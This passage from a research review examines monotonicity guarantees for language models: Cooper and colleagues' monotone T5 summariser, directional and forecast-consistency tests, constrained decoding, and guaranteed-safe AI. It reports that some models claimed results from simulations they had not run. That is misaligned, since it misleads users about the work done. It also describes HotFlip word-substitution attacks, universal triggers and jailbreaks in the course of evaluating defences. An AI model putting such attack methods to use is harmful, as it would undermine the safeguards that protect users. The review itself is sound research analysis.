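Cooper and colleagues write that their definition does not make the whole transformer monotone. The first obstacle is attention, which can reverse the order of the scores between one feed-forward layer and the next. Attention adds a weighted average of transformed states to each word's own state. If a word attends only to itself and the transformation multiplies its state by −2, the state h becomes h − 2h = −h. In the example, the scores of 6 and 8 become −6 and −8, so the state that ranked higher now ranks lower.

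Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a state from growing too large, can also break monotonicity. T5, the transformer in their experiment, divides each number by the root-mean-square size of the whole state. The state (1, 1) has a size of 1, so it stays the same. The state (7, 1) has a size of 5, so it becomes (1.4, 0.2). Raising the first input from 1 to 7 therefore lowers the second output from 1 to 0.2.

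The guarantee also does not cover the model's input or output. A stricter prompt may not start with higher scores, because the classifiers that define the directions can misjudge a new text. Even if the scores are higher, the answer may not be more cautious, because the model still has to turn its final states into words.

Cooper and colleagues compare their design to logic circuits that allow NOT gates only at the inputs. This comparison shows how little the constraint rules out. Such a circuit can compute the exclusive-or of x and y as

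(x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y).

If a circuit has NOT gates only at its inputs, every later gate is monotone, but raising an input can still lower the result. Moving all the NOT gates to the inputs at most about doubles a circuit's size, whereas banning them altogether can make it exponentially larger. Attention can similarly supply negated values by passing both a number and its negative to the next layer. This may explain how the model can stay accurate, but it means monotone feed-forward layers don't make the answer monotone in any part of the prompt.

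### The summarisation experiment

Cooper and colleagues tested the design on T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced its feed-forward layers, which held about 24 million of those parameters. They trained the new model on about 150,000 dialogues, articles and scientific papers paired with summaries, and trained an ordinary T5-small in the same way to serve as a baseline.

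ROUGE-L scores a summary by comparing it with one written by a person, and rewards long sequences of shared words in the same order. On this measure, the monotone model scored 24.2 and the baseline 25.0 on 200 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a difference well within the margin of error. The original T5-small, without the extra training, scored 26.6. The gap between the monotone model and the baseline was similar on a second set of news articles, where they scored 12.9 and 13.3.

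The test of resistance to manipulation used an attack called HotFlip on 100 articles. HotFlip calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to the numbers representing each word would affect the model's loss. It then replaces the five words with the largest gradients, choosing the substitutes predicted to raise the loss most. An attack counted as successful if it raised the loss by more than 10%.

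| Model | ROUGE-L | Successful attacks | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 26.6 | 69% | 21.3% |
| Baseline with the same training | 25.0 | 63% | 16.2% |
| Monotone feed-forward layers | 24.2 | 19% | 5.2% |

The fall from 63% to 19% is far too large to be chance variation among the 100 articles. The monotone model started with a slightly higher loss, which makes the same rise a smaller percentage, but this explains little of the difference. The average absolute rise was also smaller, at 0.14 compared with 0.35 for the baseline.

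These figures measure the loss, not the quality of the summaries. Cooper and colleagues define a successful attack as one that lowers ROUGE-L by more than 10%, but report no results on that measure.

The figures also come from one trained model of each kind. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two other random seeds and take the identical results as evidence of stability. But HotFlip as they describe it makes no random choices, so repeating it on the same trained models should give the same results. A newly trained monotone model might do better or worse.

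A second attack searched for universal triggers, short sequences of words that raise the loss when placed before any article. The triggers barely affected the models, raising the loss by 0.97% for the original model, 0.89% for the baseline and 0.73% for the monotone model. Cooper and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from such small differences.

None of their experiments tests their further claim that monotone language models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The experiments used T5-small to summarise news, and the attacks only made the reference summaries less probable. A jailbreak often consists of fluent sentences that change the apparent purpose of a request, and resistance to five strange word substitutions is weak evidence that a model would resist one.

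### Weaker gradients or fewer bad inputs?

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the monotone layers resist HotFlip because they weaken the gradients it relies on. If the activations in g level off for large inputs, some units stop responding to further increases. Since g has no negative weights, raising the scores further can't make those units responsive again. The gradients then give HotFlip less information about which words to replace.

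But weak gradients can make bad inputs harder to find without removing them. Suppose an attacker can change one number, x, which starts at 0. The loss is 1 when x is below 3 and 5 otherwise. The gradient at x = 0 is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who tries x = 4 still finds the higher loss.

Security researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identified three forms, in which gradients are missing or incorrect, vary at random, or are too small or too large to use. Gradients that are too small are closest to the effect Cooper and colleagues propose. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), gradient masking is one of the most common reasons a defence seems to work and later fails.

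The usual check for gradient masking is to run attacks that don't use gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that an attack that uses sound gradients should do better than one without them, so if the attack without gradients does better, the defence may be masking them. The paper and its appendix report no such check on the word substitutions. The search for universal triggers may not have used gradients, but it was too weak against every model to be informative.

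Better tests would be easy to run on a model this small. T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 entries, so a program could try every substitute at a given position and keep the one that raises the loss most. It could also take the substitutions that HotFlip found for the baseline and apply them to the monotone model. If many of these still raised its loss, the low success rate would reflect a failed search. If few did, the monotone model would probably be less sensitive to such substitutions.

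The explanation may also be wrong. In the simplest case, with one direction, the score after a layer is s + g(s), so its slope is 1 plus the slope of g. Even if g levels off completely, the slope is 1, so the gradient passes through that layer at full strength. The argument also assumes an activation that levels off for large inputs. ReLU doesn't level off, and Cooper and colleagues don't say which activation they used.

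The model could also be less sensitive to substitutions because the new layers can change a state only along the p chosen directions, while T5-small's original layers could change all 512 numbers in any way. Cooper and colleagues do not report how many directions they used or what the directions measured. If there were only a few, the new layers would be much weaker than the old ones, which could reduce sensitivity whether or not g was monotone. A fair control would use the same formula for F but allow negative weights in g. The baseline seems to have kept T5's original layers instead, so the comparison can't separate the effect of monotonicity from the effect of the new design.

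### Other attempts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of this experiment or a version with a larger model. Other work on monotonicity in language models has different aims.

*MonoCon* (Gokhale, 2025) attached a monotone network to the end of a pre-trained sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for comparison, to make those lists more compact. The number of dimensions needed to capture 99% of their variation fell from 292 to 86, while the score on a sentence-similarity test fell only from 81.78 to 81.25. Gokhale also describes the lists as 1.4 times more robust, but this refers to the error in reconstructing them from fewer dimensions, not resistance to attack. The encoder itself is unconstrained, so the method doesn't guarantee how a change in the text affects the result.

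Gokhale's test on images included the kind of control that the T5 experiment lacks, an added network without sign restrictions. The encoder alone needed 125 dimensions. Adding the unrestricted network reduced this to 78, and adding a monotone network of the same shape instead reduced it to 14, so the monotonicity constraint was responsible for much of the reduction.

Monotonicity can also describe how training responds to people's preferences. Developers often train language models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a person's choice of the better one. Training is monotone in this sense if each choice makes the preferred response more likely. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) tested this on six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that a training step sometimes lowered the preferred response's score.

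Preference training can make the preferred response less likely because it rewards the gap between the two responses' scores. If the preferred response falls from −10 to −12 and the rejected one from −11 to −15, the gap grows from 1 to 3 even though both responses have become less likely. Bareilles and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, adding a preference with a very small weight to a fully trained model's data never narrows the gap between the two responses. They call this local pairwise monotonicity. It covers only small changes to the training data, so a model trained this way can still give a less cautious answer to a stricter prompt.

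## Which checks and guarantees exist for general-purpose models now?

Nobody has yet built a general-purpose language model that is monotone from prompt to answer. Developers can still test a model for answers that change in the wrong direction when the prompt changes, and they can surround the model with components whose behaviour they can guarantee.

### Directional tests

A directional test changes a text in a way that should move the model's answer in only one direction, then compares the two answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) made such tests part of CheckList, a tool for testing language software. One test adds a negative phrase to a text and checks that the model doesn't rate the text as more positive. Two texts that fail the test are a counterexample pair, although their order depends on the tester's judgement. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice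 as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran a directional test on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. They described 1,560 suspects from the COMPAS records and asked the model whether to grant each one bail. They then asked about ten altered versions of each suspect, with a better or worse criminal record but the same demographic details. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because only a few facts varied, so the model could follow a simple rule.

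Broader tests find more failures. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) covers 36 rules about how an answer should change, or stay the same, when the input changes. Over 549,548 tests, the average failure rate was 18%, and GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%.

Newer models also fail when they act as agents. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a leak at a chemical plant but has instructions to wait for a legal review. The researchers raised the stakes in five steps, from a contained leak to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They did not specify which decision was right. As the stakes rose, an agent could keep the same decision or change it once, but it should not switch back and forth.

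The researchers also wrote each step in five wordings with the same facts and ran each version 100 times. No model met their coherence standards, which include monotonicity, in all three jobs. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. A model may therefore pass or fail a directional test that uses a single wording because of that wording.

### Consistency tests on forecasts

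Forecasts are easier to test because when one event entails another, the second must be at least as probable. A strike that starts by June has also started by December, so a forecaster who says 40% for June and 35% for December has made a mistake. We can detect this mistake without waiting to see whether the strike happens.

Fluri and colleagues tested a related rule on quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. They asked 50 such questions, each about five years between 2025 and 2040, and scored the order of the forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely reversed). They counted scores above 0.2 as serious violations, which excludes small reversals such as a single swap between two neighbouring years (0.05). GPT-4 committed serious violations on 16% of the questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 42%.

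In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested models' probabilities directly, using pairs of events in which the first implies the second, so the second must be at least as likely. They counted only violations at least as serious as giving an event a 50% probability and its opposite 60%. Even so, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed on 27% of the pairs from prediction markets and 18% of those from news articles.

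*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) presents models with a situation at four levels of evidence, across which the probability should move steadily in one direction. In English, the estimates of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, moved the wrong way in 28–33% of cases. The same models broke a simpler rule, that two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, in only 0–10% of cases.

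The test itself may account for part of the high failure rates. The rates are very similar across models from three companies, which suggests that some of the evidence may not be in the order Cho and Koshiyama intended. As with the thermometer readings in the previous section, it can be hard to say which way a new fact should move a conclusion.

A model's consistency also depends on whether it can see its earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of related forecasts. Some sets involved thresholds, such as the rule that a film can't be more likely to get a rating of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in a set in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro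 contradicted itself in three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4, a smaller Google model, in one.

The models therefore seem able to apply the rules when given the other answers. But a service that answers thousands of people separately doesn't give the model the other answers, so two customers with related questions may get contradictory answers.

Another measure of such contradictions is how much money someone could make by betting on them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. In one example, one model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined. If each bet pays 1 when the return falls in its range, someone could buy the two separate bets for 0.7833 and sell the combined bet for 0.8167. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, leaving a profit of about 0.033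 on three bets, or 0.011 per bet.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to test variations in the prompt. Adding a news headline about the company increased the contradictions, and adding irrelevant details could increase them tenfold.

### What passing a test leaves open

A model can pass a sample of questions and still have failures that a targeted search would find, as with random checks of a network's inputs. Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave the most weight changed half of its predictions of "no violation".

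Consistent answers can also be useless. A forecaster that always says 50% never gives a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one, and it also passes the test for opposite events. Andrews and Sarkar describe a consistent but absurd forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

More consistent models tend to be more accurate, but some consistency tests predict accuracy much better than others. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy across a range of forecasters. For a test of conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For the test in which one event implies another, it was only 0.51 and 0.21, so monotonicity in this sense is a fairly weak sign of a good forecaster.

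Correcting one kind of inconsistency doesn't reliably correct the others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious violations on opposite events fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts until they passed one consistency test more often, and found no reliable improvement on other tests or in accuracy.

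### Guaranteeing the form of an answer

Some properties of a language model's output can hold by construction. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives every possible token a probability. A program can set the probability to zero for any token that would break a required format and rescale the others to sum to 1. The answer then always has the required format, unless the model reaches its length limit before finishing.

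Suppose a clinic wants a model to label each message "Urgent" or "Not urgent", and a program blocks any token that fits neither label. For one message, the model gives the first token a 45% chance of being "Not", 30% of being "Urgent" and 25% of being "I", as in "I can't tell". The program rules out "I", which raises "Not" to 45/75 = 60% and "Urgent" to 40%. After "Not", the model would write "sure" 90% of the time and "urgent" 10%. The program rules out "sure", so "urgent" must follow.

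| Answer | Without the restriction | With the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell" | 25% | 0% |
| "Not sure" | 40.5% | 0% |
| "Not urgent" | 4.5% | 60% |
| "Urgent" | 30% | 40% |

Every answer now has the right form, but the restriction has changed uncertain answers to "Not urgent". The model was originally more likely to answer "Urgent" than "Not urgent", by 30 to 4.5. The program could preserve that ratio by generating complete answers and discarding those in the wrong format, but this would take about three attempts per message. Adding "Not sure" to the permitted answers would be better.

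Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The 14 tasks required answers in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. The models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks without constrained decoding and on all 14 with it.

The restriction also made the content more accurate, partly because it forced models to write prices as numbers instead of text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the smallest Llama model rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with one of the two programs tested. But when a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model overall requested only the search, which the format allowed. The Llama model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This response still received full marks because the scoring checked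 only that the email had a body.

Other studies have found that format constraints can make answers worse. According to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that requiring formats such as JSON made models reason less well, and Park and colleagues found that simple masking favours valid answers with worse content. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe how a constraint could cause a wrong answer to a maths problem. If the format forbids commas, a model that was about to write "89,000" might write "890000" instead of "89000".

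Training a model to work within a particular grammar can recover some of the loss. In *GrammarRL* (2026), models trained this way scored 9.8 points higher on average than models under the restriction alone, across three tasks and three model sizes.

A required format can guarantee monotonicity within a single answer. Suppose a program needs the probability that a strike will start by the end of March, June and September. It can request the chance that the strike starts in each quarter and allow only whole numbers from 0 to 100. If the model outputs 10, 15 and 5, the program adds them up to get 10%, 25% and 30%. No number can be negative, so a later deadline never gets a lower probability. The program has to cap the totals at 100%, which doesn't change their order. The networks of Krasnov and colleagues keep their coefficients in order in a similar way. But the guarantee doesn't apply if someone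 asks about June in a separate chat, and the numbers may still be poor forecasts.

### Scoring features that a language model extracts

A builder can have a language model extract features from a text and apply a monotone model only to those features, as Zhang and Alanwar did for words like "some" and "most". Extracting features with a language model is well established. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had a language model extract readable features from texts for a program that learns rules. The predictions used far fewer features than those based on SciBERT, a model that converts scientific text into long lists of numbers, and were about as good. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a method that splits a language model's overall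 judgement of, say, a research paper into a sum of scores for features such as rigour and novelty.

Making the second step monotone would be simple, but there seem to be no published tests of a complete system of this kind, except in narrow cases such as Zhang and Alanwar's.

Suppose a clinic ranks messages by urgency. A language model extracts the severity of the symptoms, from 0 to 10, and the number of hours since they began. The urgency score is five times the severity plus the hours, so raising either number alone can't lower it.

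One message reads, "My father has had chest pain for three hours." The model extracts a severity of 7, and the score is 5 × 7 + 3 = 38. A second version adds, "He has stopped complaining now, but he is hard to wake." This is a worse emergency, but the model might lower the severity to 3 because the complaints have stopped, and the score would fall to 18. The monotonicity guarantee would still hold, since it only covers the step from severity to score.

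Even if the severity doesn't fall, it may not rise as it should. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that language models rely too heavily on a patient's main complaint when information arrives in stages. A model with that weakness might leave the severity at 7. The monotone malware detectors had the same limitation, because they were only as reliable as the step that turned a file into features.

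The hybrid is still more useful than a single score from a language model. A nurse who reads the second message can change the severity to 9 and know that the urgency will rise, in this case to 48. Testers can also concentrate on the extraction step, because the remaining errors in direction must occur there.

The clinic could extend the guarantee to the text itself by borrowing the design of MalSets. The language model would score each sentence separately, and the program would keep the highest severity. If "He is hard to wake" scores 9, nothing else in the message can bring the severity below 9. The program would have to store each sentence's score, because a language model may score the same sentence differently a second time.

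Adding a sentence could then never lower the urgency, even if it corrected an earlier one by saying that the patient was only asleep. That may be acceptable for a clinic, where a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm, but most uses need a model that can withdraw a conclusion.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose much broader guarantees, which would put numerical limits on the risk from an AI system's behaviour. Their approach has three parts:

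- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is correct.

The motorway from an earlier section is a small example. Its world model is the rule for how traffic moves from one segment to the next, its specification is that no density may exceed 40, and its proof is a barrier certificate. If a language model wrote a plan for controlling the traffic, the verifier could check the plan without analysing the language model, which would avoid the difficulty of verifying a transformer.

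The main objection is that nobody knows how to write such a specification for properties like honesty or harmlessness. Whether a reply is honest depends on its meaning in context and how the reader will understand it. The same information about a drug dose may help a nurse and endanger someone else. A builder could instead require a classifier's harm score to stay below some limit, but a proof about the score would inherit the classifier's mistakes, just as the urgency score inherits mistakes in the extracted severity.

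The proposal partly answers this objection by defining safety in terms of effects on the world instead of the wording of a reply. It also allows a limit on the probability of harm instead of requiring certainty. This answer is convincing for a power grid or a motorway, where engineers can measure the dangerous quantities and already have good models of how they change. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because the world model would have to predict what people do after reading the chatbot's replies.

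Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that tests alone can't establish safety, and that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide stronger evidence. The test results above support the first point, because a model whose decisions can change almost completely with the wording is hard to certify from samples. But the weakness of testing doesn't show that anyone can write the specifications a proof would need.

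Since 2024, language models have become much better at calculating with a world model that someone supplies. Filbry and colleagues invented sets of proteins, gave models all the relevant probabilities, and asked how likely each protein was after a series of experiments. Several models that could reason at length before answering came very close to the exact probabilities. In a harder version that required simulation, models sometimes reported results from simulations they hadn't run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a working simulation, and its answers were nearly correct. Calculation is therefore becoming less of an obstacle than writing an accurate world model.

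In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed another approach, called Scientist AI. Their system would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is too high. This avoids the need for a complete formal definition of harm, but it requires reliable probability estimates.

Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of a leak, a 50% chance of damage if there is a leak, and a 5% chance of damage if there isn't. These estimates imply an overall chance of damage of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. If the model's direct estimate of that chance is 9%, a 10% limit would block the action under the calculated figure but allow it under the direct estimate.

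*Latent Coherence* (2026) reports how well seven models followed this rule. Some had inconsistencies that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, and no fixed correction could remove them. The two best models deviated from the rule by no more than about 2 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for many forecasts, but an acceptable limit on the risk of a catastrophe would be far below 2%, so an error of that size could decide whether the system blocked the action.
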